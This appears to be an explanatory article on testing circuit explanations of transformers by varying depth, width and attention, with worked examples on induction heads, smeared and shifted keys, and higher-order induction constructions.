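# Testing circuit explanations of neural networks by changing depth, width and attention

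## How a circuit account yields predictions about model size

A circuit account is a claim about which parts of a trained neural network perform a task, what each part computes and in what order. Researchers usually arrive at one by experimenting on a single trained network, but it also has implications for other networks, including ones nobody has trained yet. For example, if a task takes two steps in sequence and each layer can carry out only one of them, a network with a single layer should fail. Researchers can test this prediction by training a single-layer network on the task.

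The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and the predictions only make sense with their parts in view.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Every position in the sequence keeps its own vector from the first layer to the last, and the layers change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Writing h for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

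h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FFN(h′)

Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. For each position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In most language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms the vector at each position separately, so a computation in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one normally needs one layer per lookup.

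Five numbers describe the size of such a network:

- Depth, L, is the number of layers.
- Width, d, is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.
- The number of heads is how many attend in parallel within one layer.
- Head dimension is the length of the vectors each head works with, usually d divided by the number of heads, and often 64 or 128.
- FFN width is the size of the hidden layer inside the feed-forward network, often 4d.

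Depth limits how many steps can run in sequence, and width limits how much a position can hold at once. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, because whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer deletes it. They expect this space to be in heavy demand because, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 feed-forward neurons for every residual stream dimension.

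Depth and width also fix most of the parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. In each layer the query, key and value matrices together take 3d² weights, and the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the residual stream takes another d². If the FFN width is 4d, the two feed-forward matrices take 4d² each. That makes 12d² per layer, and for the whole network

N ≈ 12 × L × d²

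*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count, which leaves out small terms and the table that converts tokens into vectors. For another FFN width F, the total is L × (4d² + 2dF).

Under the formula, changing depth alone also changes the parameter count. A two-layer network with d = 256 has about 1.57 million parameters, and removing a layer halves that. If the smaller network does worse, the missing layer or the missing parameters could be the cause. A fixed-budget comparison restores the total by widening the remaining layer by a factor of √2, to 362, but then both depth and width have changed. Changing width alone is also difficult. Reducing d from 256 to 128 with the FFN at 4d leaves each layer with a quarter of its weights. In a fixed-FFN comparison, with the hidden layer held at 1,024, each layer keeps 42% of its weights, but its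 feed-forward network becomes eight times as wide as the residual stream.

Trading depth for width often makes little difference on ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after correcting for a small difference in parameter count, a 6-layer model of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of a 48-layer model of width 1,600. This is weak evidence against predictions about the depth that particular tasks need, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and perhaps only a few of them take many sequential steps to predict.

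### Where circuit accounts come from

A circuit consists of some components of the network's computational graph and the connections that carry information between them. To show that a particular set of components performs a computation, researchers intervene on the network while it runs.

The main tool is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the internal values computed during the run. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the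 landmark, this doesn't pick out components that handle grammar or represent that the answer should be a place. Repeating the procedure across layers and positions shows where the relevant information is.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the activation to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who ran only the restoring experiment would report a one-part circuit, and any depth prediction based on that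 report would be one layer short.

Component ablation is a cruder method that replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model performs. A known problem is that other heads may compensate. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, these backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so an important head looked less important than it was. Real circuits are also messier than toy ones. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

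Patching and component ablation both leave the trained weights unchanged, and component ablation gives evidence about what one network uses. An architecture ablation trains new networks with one design feature changed, to find out which features training can do without. The two kinds of ablation can give different results. Removing the second layer from a trained four-layer network may well make it fail, since the third layer's weights fit inputs that no longer arrive, but a three-layer network trained from scratch may do the task perfectly well.

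### From account to prediction

The derivation has four steps.

1. The account implies that the task takes some number of sequential steps, or some number of dimensions, or a certain kind of attention.
2. The architecture supplies a known amount of it.
3. Training finds the solution whenever the architecture has room for it. This is an assumption.
4. Performance should therefore change in a stated way as the architecture changes.

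Depth is the easiest quantity to reason about, but other quantities, such as the number of attention heads, can also limit what a model can compute. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) starts from a selection task that two narrow heads can solve but a single head of unlimited width cannot.

A toy task adapted from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) illustrates the four steps. A prompt lists the jobs of 1,000 women ("Helen is a doctor"), then the mothers of 1,000 children ("John's mother is Helen"), and ends by asking for the job of John's mother. The experimenter draws each job at random from 1,000 possible jobs, and each mother at random from the 1,000 women. For simplicity, each fact takes up one position, and so does the question.

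Suppose that patching on a trained four-layer network has produced the following account. In an early layer, a head at the question's position matches "John" to the fact about John's mother and copies "Helen". In a later layer, another head matches "Helen" to the fact about her job and copies "doctor". The later head can't start before "Helen" arrives, because its query contains her name. So the task takes two attention layers in sequence, and a one-layer network supplies one. If training finds this solution whenever it can, accuracy should sit near the floor at L = 1, jump at L = 2 and stay flat after that. (A different circuit would give the same numbers: the position with John's fact could fetch "doctor" first, and the question could then collect it from there. Only patching would tell the two apart.)

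However, the circuit account alone does not rule out a cleverer one-layer solution. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no network below a given size can do the task. A construction, which is a hand-designed set of weights, shows instead that a network of a given size can do it. The two heads just described are most of a construction for two layers, and Peng and colleagues give a lower bound for one layer.

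The proof treats the layer as three people passing messages. Faye knows all the jobs, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier, at the question's position, knows only that the question concerns John. In a single attention layer, the question's position receives a sum of contributions from the facts, before any fact's position has received information from another. So Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier but not to each other. Grace only has to send "Helen", the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen's job, so she has to describe the whole job list, which takes n log₂ n bits for n people. If she sends fewer, at least two different job lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't reliably answer some questions.

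A layer with H heads, each returning m numbers at p bits of precision, lets Faye send H(m + 1)p bits. She needs about 9,966 bits for 1,000 people. One head of dimension 256 with 16-bit numbers lets her send 4,112, so the theorem implies an error rate of at least about 20%. Widening the layer to 362, to match the parameter count of the two-layer network, lets her send 5,808 bits and lowers the minimum error to about 14%. The theorem is therefore weaker than the prediction from the circuit account. It allows a narrow one-layer network up to 80% accuracy, where the circuit account suggested almost none, and it sets no limit on accuracy at widths of roughly 620 and above.

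Width predictions are even looser. In the two-layer solution, the question's position ends up holding "John", "Helen" and "doctor" together. This takes 3,000 dimensions if every name and job gets its own dimension, but a little over 30 might be enough if each gets a ten-digit binary code. Constructions tend towards the higher end of this range. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for building algorithms into weights by hand, that when there is no need to keep the width small, each layer typically writes only into dimensions that are still zero. A construction's width is therefore enough for the task, but a trained network may need far less.

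### Kinds of prediction

A threshold prediction names a depth or width at which performance changes sharply. It is the easiest kind of prediction to refute, and it needs both a construction showing that a model at the threshold can do the task and a lower bound showing that a model just below it can't. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) provides both. It proves that a class of transformers with limited numerical precision can do exactly what programs in a small counting language called C-RASP can do, layer for layer. Its predictions come from this proof rather than from a circuit found in a trained network. The test task is to recognise strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, a set called L_k. The theory predicts that a transformer with k layers can recognise L_{k+2} but not L_{k+3}. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of one to ten layers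 without position encodings, which usually mark each token's place in the sequence.

| Layers | Hardest set predicted possible | Accuracy (%) | Next set, predicted impossible | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₃ | 100 | L₄ | 22 |
| 2 | L₄ | 100 | L₅ | 51 |
| 3 | L₅ | 100 | L₆ | 37 |
| 4 | L₆ | 100 | L₇ | 49 |
| 5 | L₇ | 100 | L₈ | 75 |
| 6 | L₈ | 95 | L₉ | 66 |
| 7 | L₉ | 95 | L₁₀ | 77 |
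| 8 | L₁₀ | 96 | L₁₁ | 31 |
| 9 | L₁₁ | 96 | L₁₂ | 27 |
| 10 | L₁₂ | 62 | not tested | |

The break in accuracy falls where predicted at every depth up to nine, which is impressive for a prediction with no free parameters. However, models with seven layers reach 77% on a set they should be unable to recognise, so a model that "can't recognise" a set can evidently still get many strings right. Models with ten layers reach only 62% on a set for which a working solution provably exists.

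A circuit account can also predict saturation, the point beyond which more depth or width should bring little improvement. In the lookup task, a third layer should hardly help. This is a weak test, because performance also flattens when a task reaches its ceiling or the training data run out. But it can help researchers avoid overestimating the depth a task requires. A larger network may spread a short computation over all its layers, so the number of layers that show an effect in a patching experiment is a poor estimate of the number required. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers of several depths with a seven-step algorithm and finds the same trend across layers each time, stretched to fit the network's depth. The task still requires some minimum number of layers.

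If each layer performs one round of a repeated procedure, a circuit account may also predict how much each added layer should reduce the error or lengthen the chain the network can handle. This prediction is most useful when two candidate procedures improve at different rates.

The most specific kind of prediction is a rescue, in which a changed form of attention removes the need for a layer. If the prompt in the lookup task always put Helen's job directly after the fact about John's mother, an ordinary transformer should still need two layers, one to pass "John" along to the next position and one to match it there. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, have the same structure. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a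 two-layer one to do this task. If a head could instead compare its query with the key of the position just before the one it copies from, a single layer should be enough. The benefit should disappear if the facts are shuffled. A general shortage of parameters would not produce this pattern, since the change in attention adds almost none.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

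The third step of the derivation is usually the weakest. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that chains together k lookups in the prompt and k in tables that the network has to memorise. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the task exactly. They also proved that if every training example has the full length, a broad class of learning methods, a standard stand-in for gradient descent, needs data or computing time exponential in k. When shorter chains are mixed in, gradient descent can train the same architecture with an amount of data polynomial in k. Someone who varied depth but trained only on full-length chains would probably see failure at every depth and might wrongly conclude that the construction was irrelevant.

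Training may also find a different solution from the one in the account. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines language models with the same architecture and training recipe that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of a run. On a task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, some models need two heads to carry the relevant information and others need three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy did not change. Predictions based on the exact number of heads in one trained network are therefore fragile. A minimum number of sequential steps should be a more reliable basis for prediction if the different solutions share that minimum.

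Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) made the broadest comparison of theory with training in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They tested seven formal theories' predictions about which tasks are easy or hard for transformers, using small transformers trained for each task and large language models. Predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Predictions of ease tend to rest on handmade constructions, which training is not guaranteed to find. For depth experiments, this suggests that failure below a lower bound is a safer prediction than success at the depth a construction uses.

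A prediction that a network will fail can be right for the wrong reason. Several of the seven theories class parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones) as hard because of limits on what transformers can express. But Altabaa and colleagues found that their networks couldn't fit even the training examples, which points to trouble with optimisation. A one-layer network that fails the lookup task may also be failing because of a problem with training. A sensible control is to train it on single lookups with the same settings and several seeds. If it learns those but still fails at double lookups, a general problem with training is much less likely to be the explanation.

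## Induction heads: two layers, or one layer with changed attention

Transformers are good at repeating patterns from earlier in a text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and "Mrs" comes up again, a trained model will usually predict "Dursley". More generally, it continues the sequence A B … A with B. Researchers have traced this ability to a circuit of two attention heads. If this explanation is correct, a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form the circuit, but a specific change to attention should make the second layer unnecessary.

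### The circuit and what it predicts

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token into the current position's residual stream. In the sequence A B … A, the position holding B then also contains the information that A came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A forms a query from A and compares it with keys computed from the copied tokens. The key at B's position matches best, so the head attends there. The value at that position still represents B, so the head outputs B and the model predicts it.

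Elhage and colleagues tested the model on a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the string had none of the usual regularities of language. So the heads aren't just recalling common word pairs from training.

Larger models contain the circuit too. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) switched off heads with the attention pattern of induction heads in seven models with between 51 million and 7 billion parameters. In every model, a group of three to six heads was necessary for induction, and switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did much less damage. The three largest models got only 1 to 5% of the artificial test prompts right when intact, so they had only a weak ability to lose. Xu trained the smallest model from six seeds, and each of the resulting models used different heads.

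A first-layer head computes the key at B's position from B alone, perhaps with some information about position. The key contains no information about A having come just before, so a query from the final A cannot pick out B. A one-layer network should therefore fail at induction, a two-layer network should succeed, and further layers should add little.

Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer networks use a cruder method, in which heads learn associations between three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". At "in", the head attends to an earlier "keep" and makes "mind" more likely. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" more likely, because it computes where to attend separately from what to output. Such a network can repeat a word where general statistics make it plausible, but it can't predict the next word from what followed the current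 word last time.

In another two-layer route to the same result, a first-layer head at the final A finds the earlier A and copies its position, and a second-layer head then attends to the position after that. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Both routes need two layers, so a depth experiment can't distinguish them.

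### From one layer against two to smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers, a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, and only some had feed-forward networks. To measure how much a model learns from its context, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. (The nat is a unit of loss. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.) Induction heads appeared during the same part of training. Neither change happened in the one-layer model.

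This fits the prediction, but Olsson and colleagues call it "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways. At this width, a second layer adds at least 2.4 million weights and 12 heads, which the network can use for anything.

So they tried a much smaller change. If the account is right, a one-layer network lacks a key at B's position that depends on the token before B. Olsson and colleagues supplied one by blending each key with its neighbour, which they called smearing:

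new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Here j is a position and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns separately. When s is close to 0, the key at B's position is nearly A's key, and a single head can perform induction on its own. In a one-layer network with 12 heads, the change adds 12 trainable numbers.

They predicted that the abrupt improvement would now occur in a one-layer network and might come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, they expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. When they trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, the one-layer model now showed the improvement, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model did.

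This is a stronger test than the depth comparison, because many accounts predict that a second layer will help, including any on which the task simply needs more parameters, heads or processing. Smearing changes only whether a key has access to the previous token, which is what an ordinary one-layer network lacks on the induction account. Depth, width, the number of heads and the training data stay the same. If induction needed two rounds of attention for some other reason, the one-layer network with smearing should still have failed. Its success also makes a general training problem an unlikely explanation for the ordinary one-layer network's failure, since almost the same network learned under the same conditions.

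The rescue shows what a one-layer network lacks, but it doesn't settle how an ordinary two-layer network gets it. A key that includes the previous token might also help with other tasks in natural text, such as recognising two-word phrases. Using component ablations, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all the learning from context in small attention-only models came from induction heads. They were more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

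### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

The informal argument about keys is not a lower bound. Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky prove one in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They define a network's size as

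size = h × m × p

where h is the number of heads, m is the embedding dimension (the width) and p is the number of bits of precision. FFN width doesn't count, because the theorem already allows each position to apply any function it likes before and after attention. The result is that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on every sequence of length n only if its size grows at least in proportion to n. This holds even if there are only three different symbols.

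The proof uses a message-passing game like the one for the lookup task, but with two players. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number between 1 and k and has to name the bit at that place in her list. Alice can send him one message, but she doesn't know his number, so she has to describe the whole list, which takes k bits.

Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it to play the game. They set up a sequence of k pairs followed by a question mark. The second symbol in each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first is a 0, except in the pair that Bob is asking about, where it is a question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the sequence is

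0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The final question mark appears once earlier in the sequence, followed by Alice's third bit. So the transformer's output at the last position is the bit Bob needs.

Alice can compute her share of each head's result alone. Both players know the query, because it comes from the final question mark, and the keys and values at her positions depend only on her own bits and their places in the sequence. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which takes m numbers, and their total weight, which takes one. Bob adds the contributions from the other positions and finishes the calculation. Up to a constant factor, the message is h × m × p bits long. It must be at least k bits long, and k is about half of n, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n.

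A two-layer network can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length n. Doubling n doubles the size the theorem requires of a one-layer network but adds only a fixed number of bits to the precision a two-layer network needs. In this sense, the one-layer network has to be exponentially larger.

The proof also shows why smearing helps. Alice can compute her share only because the key for each of her bits doesn't depend on the symbol before it, which Bob holds. Smeared keys do depend on that symbol, so she can't compute her message and the theorem doesn't apply.

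### Key-value shifting

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, also derived a new form of attention from the induction circuit. It lets each head shift values as well as keys:

new key(j) = a₁ × key(j) + a₂ × key(j − 1)

new value(j) = b₁ × value(j) + b₂ × value(j − 1)

Each head learns its own four numbers. An induction head needs the previous token's key and the current token's value, so a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

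Xu and colleagues prove that one layer with a single head of width d can then perform induction exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with has width 2d, because each position has to store the previous token as well as its own. This suggests that the change reduces the width needed as well as the depth, but both results are constructions, and Xu and colleagues note that they have not proved that ordinary attention needs the greater width.

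They tested the depth claim on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token is always followed by the same token. The networks had a width of 1,024.

| Network | Parameters, relative to one ordinary layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary layer | 1 | struggles to learn induction |
| Two ordinary layers | 2 | learns it perfectly |
| One layer with key-value shifting | 1, plus four numbers per head | learns it perfectly, and much faster |

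Going from two ordinary layers to four did not speed up learning, which agrees with the expected saturation. The one-layer network with shifting learned faster than the two-layer network despite having half as many parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain why one ordinary layer fails. When Xu and colleagues reduced the width to eight, two ordinary layers learned very poorly and did worse than one layer with shifting. This fits the argument about width, although many things become difficult at once in a network that narrow.

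To check whether the new attention is simply better at everything, Xu and colleagues trained networks to memorise about 200 three-token sequences and predict the third token from the first two. An ordinary single layer can already handle tasks of this type, so the induction account gives no reason to expect an improvement. The new attention neither improved nor worsened performance at any of the three model sizes they tried.

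They also report better performance or faster convergence in language models with more than 10 billion parameters. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the circuit account. Models that size have dozens of layers and can form induction heads without the changed attention, so the benefit could come from easier training or from some other use of the shifted keys and values.

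### Phase-space attention

With smearing and key-value shifting, training decides how much of the previous key to use. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, fix the amount in advance and change the queries in the same way:

new query(t) = query(t) + γ × (query(t) − query(t − 1))

new key(j) = key(j) + γ × (key(j) − key(j − 1))

The experimenter sets the coupling γ before training, so the method adds no trainable parameters. It leaves the value vectors unchanged. The name comes from physics, where phase space describes an object by its position and momentum. Here, the difference between neighbouring vectors corresponds to momentum. *Momentum Attention* (2026), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, used the same differences and reported 83.4% accuracy on induction with one layer, compared with 1.2% for standard attention.

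Multiplying out the second formula shows how this gets around the one-layer obstacle:

new key(j) = (1 + γ) × key(j) − γ × key(j − 1)

The key at B's position now contains A's key with a minus sign, but training can compensate by adjusting the weights that produce queries and keys. As with smearing, the lower bound still holds, because the new network falls outside its assumptions.

Maitra and colleagues add a simpler argument. If a head's keys depend only on the token at each position, the head cannot distinguish the position after the earlier A from the other candidates, so it can do no better than chance. In a test with 14 pairs of tokens, its attention would peak at the right position at most 7.7% of the time, regardless of width or precision. The argument predicts that changing only the keys in the attention formula will be enough, while changing only the queries will not help, because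 the keys will still carry no information about preceding tokens.

To test this, they trained small networks of width 64 with a head dimension of 16, using three seeds and 3,000 training steps for each variant. Random guessing would score 7.1%. For variants that require choosing a coupling, the table gives the best score across the settings tried, which somewhat overstates their performance.

| Variant | Accuracy (%) |
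|---|---|
| One ordinary layer | 3.3 |
| One layer, queries changed | 3.3 |
| One layer, queries and keys changed | 81.1 |
| One layer, keys changed | 94.9 |
| One layer, previous vector added instead of subtracted | 42.8 |
| One layer, mixture learned in training | 100.0 |
| Two ordinary layers | 3.6 |

The most informative comparison is between changing the queries and changing the keys. Both changes bring in the previous position in the same way, but only changing the keys works, which is the change the circuit account calls for. The network that learned its own mixture also changed the keys, subtracting the previous key from the current one, and left the queries almost unchanged. Maitra and colleagues had expected it to treat queries and keys alike. They conclude that anyone who only wants accurate one-layer induction should change the keys alone, but they prefer the symmetric version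 for mathematical reasons.

It also makes sense that one ordinary layer scores below chance, because a head can most easily match the final A with the earlier A, which is one position before the right answer.

In the last row, the ordinary two-layer network was still at 2.4% after 9,000 steps, although two ordinary layers can represent induction and Maitra and colleagues had predicted that such a network would learn the task. Someone who had only compared one layer with two would have seen no benefit from depth and might have rejected a correct account. The problem was probably in training, since ordinary networks with two or more layers easily learned a different induction task in another of their experiments. The rescue worked even though the depth comparison was misleading.

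The theorem about one-layer networks can't account for the failures at this scale either. In a harder version of the test, with 14 pairs, a vocabulary of 64 tokens and added filler, one layer of phase-space attention averaged 69.1% accuracy over five seeds, while ordinary networks with one or two layers stayed at chance, 1.6%. A list of 14 tokens from that vocabulary needs only 84 bits, and a single head that returns 16 numbers at 16-bit precision, along with their total weight, can pass on 272 bits. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer network of this size. The network fails either because it can't aim its attention, as the argument about keys suggests, or because training doesn't find a less direct solution.

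### A prediction registered before training

A deep network with phase-space attention can perform induction within a single layer, using the changed keys, or across two layers, as usual. Maitra and colleagues wanted to know which mechanism training would produce, and they registered a prediction before training any of the models.

The prediction combined two estimates. Earlier experiments suggested that the best coupling falls with depth L, roughly as 4.2 × L^(−0.73). In a simplified statistical model, which treats the scores of wrong positions as independent random numbers, one-layer induction needs a coupling of about 0.9. The best coupling falls to that value at a depth of about 8.3 layers. In deeper networks it would be too weak for the one-layer route, so they should stop using that route.

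The experiment covered 192 models: eight depths (2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 16 layers), eight couplings from 0 to 2.5, and three seeds for each combination. Each sequence contained a run of 24 to 48 random tokens followed by a repeat of that run. The length of the run varied so that a network couldn't succeed by always copying from a fixed distance back. One test of which route a model used was whether a simple linear readout could recover the next token after the first layer. Another was how much accuracy fell when the coupling was set to zero in selected layers of the trained model.

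The predicted crossing did not occur. Without the coupling, the readout after one layer was at chance at every depth. With a coupling of 0.5 or more, it recovered the next token 76% of the time on average, and 83% in the 16-layer models. At a weaker coupling of 0.25, models with up to six layers used the one-layer route, but deeper ones did not. The coupling needed for the one-layer route levelled off somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5, and at that level the curves would meet only at about 25 layers. Maitra and colleagues say that their prediction was wrong by a factor of three and that deep models do not lose the one-layer route.

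The ablations support this. In models with up to eight layers, removing the coupling from the first layer alone lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, almost as much as removing it from every layer (88 points). Removing it from the last layer lowered accuracy by less than one point. In 16-layer models, the drop was 81 points for the first layer and 90 for every layer, so the coupling in later layers mattered more. However, changing the first layer also gives every later layer unfamiliar inputs, which may cause part of the drop. Activation patching could separate the two effects, but Maitra and colleagues did not use it.

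The failed prediction counts against the theory of how much coupling a network needs, and much less against the induction account. The estimate of the best coupling came from a different set-up and did not hold in this one. The statistical model also overestimated the required coupling by a factor of two to six. It seems easier to identify which resource a circuit needs than to predict how much of it a trained network will need.

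In this experiment the best coupling was zero at every depth. Ordinary models reached 99% accuracy within 500 steps, while those with a coupling of 0.5 or more levelled off between 88% and 94%. The coupled models used the one-layer route because it was available, and did worse than models that combined two ordinary layers. *Momentum Attention* had described depth and coupling as interchangeable resources, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

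The results differed in a larger and harder test, with 12 layers, 91 million parameters, a head dimension of 128 and a vocabulary of 8,192. With a coupling of 0.8, all three seeds learned induction, after 717 steps on average. Without coupling, two of three learned it, after about 2,700 steps. The difference in speed is large, but with three seeds per condition, the difference in success rate could easily be chance. Maitra and colleagues suggest that coupling helps when the task is hard for the ordinary network and the heads are wide, but they don't claim that either result holds generally. They have not shown any gain for full-scale language models.

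## Longer-context induction: when a construction's layer count is not the minimum

An ordinary induction head matches only the current token. After "the king of", it finds earlier occurrences of "of" and copies whatever followed them, including the words after "a pair of" and "most of". A head that matched all three tokens would copy only what followed "the king of". Induction of order k matches the last k tokens, so ordinary induction has order 1.

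Researchers usually study it with k-th-order Markov chains. These are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous k tokens and on nothing earlier. In a second-order chain of 0s and 1s, for example, a 1 might follow "00" 90% of the time but follow "10" only 20% of the time. A head that matched only the final 0 would mix up the two cases. The experimenter draws new probabilities for each sequence, so the network can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The simplest estimate is a count:

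estimated probability of s = (times s followed the last k tokens) / (times any token followed them)

An order-k induction head computes this by spreading its attention evenly over every position just after a match. Its query must represent the last k tokens of the sequence, and the key at each earlier position must represent the k tokens before that position. The required depth depends on whether collecting these tokens takes extra layers.

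### Many heads, or three layers

One solution uses k heads in the first layer. The first head copies the token one position back, the second copies the token two positions back, and so on. A single head in the second layer then does the matching. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version with one head per layer. Its first layer merges each position with its neighbour, and each later layer doubles the size of the merged groups, so the depth grows with the logarithm of k.

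Both constructions work without feed-forward networks. For such attention-only networks, Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower bound, on the assumption that every layer except the last attends by position alone, whatever the tokens are. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the numbers of heads in successive layers, the last of L layers cannot be an order-k induction head when

(H₁ + 1) × (H₂ + 1) × … × (H_{L−1} + 1) ≤ k − 2

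With one head per layer, this rules out two layers for k ≥ 4 and three layers for k ≥ 6. But the standard transformers that Rajaraman and colleagues trained, also with one head per layer, did better. Two layers learned chains of order 4, and three layers learned order 8, the highest they tried. Earlier researchers had reported that single-head networks couldn't get beyond order 1. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their networks succeeded when trained for long enough, so part of the apparent limit may have come from stopping training too early.

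The bound leaves out feed-forward networks and layer normalisation, which rescales a position's vector to a standard size. Standard transformers have both, and Rajaraman and colleagues used them in a construction with three layers and one head per layer that works for every k. The construction relies on one head copying several tokens at once by mixing them in suitable proportions. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on show which token came from which position, much as the digits of a number show how many ones, tens and hundreds it contains.

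At each position, the first layer writes a summary of the last k tokens, including the current one, and the second layer writes a summary of the k tokens before the current one. The third layer compares the first summary at the end of the sequence with the second summary at earlier positions. Each position needs both summaries because the token to copy comes one place after the match.

### Two layers for every k

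In 2024, the known constructions used either three layers with one head each or two layers with a number of heads that grew with k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for every k, by giving an explicit construction.

The paper first moves both summaries into the first layer, using one head for each. It then removes the second head by having the feed-forward network calculate one summary from the other. The two summaries have almost the same contents, so to get from the k tokens before a position to the k tokens ending there, the network only has to drop the oldest token and add the current one.

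For k = 3, write x(n) for the token at position n. The attention head in the first layer computes

V(n) = 1 × x(n − 1) + 3 × x(n − 2) + 9 × x(n − 3)

(In the network, the weights are divided by 13 so that they add up to one.) The feed-forward network then has to find the oldest token, x(n − 3). Its weight of 9 is larger than the other two weights combined, which come to 4. So if the network subtracts 4 from every token's total and sets negative results to zero, only the oldest token is left. Layer normalisation rescales what remains to 1. The other summary follows by arithmetic:

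U(n) = x(n) + 3 × V(n) − 27 × x(n − 3)

Suppose the current token is C and the three before it are A, B, B, in that order.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, from the attention head | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Subtract 4, set negatives to zero | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescale to isolate the oldest token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| U, from the formula | 0 | 12 | 1 |

The last row correctly summarizes B, B, C, with weights of 9 and 3 on the two Bs and 1 on C. In the second layer, the head scales U at the end of the sequence and V at every earlier position to the same length, then compares them. The score is highest exactly where the same three tokens came before in the same order. The head then averages the tokens at those positions, which gives the count.

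This removes the prediction that the required depth rises with k, and so also any predicted difference between two and three single-head layers. One layer is still too few unless the network grows with sequence length, because Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's bound already applies at k = 1. The three-layer construction had never shown that two layers were too few, and the only lower bound available applied to networks without feed-forward parts.

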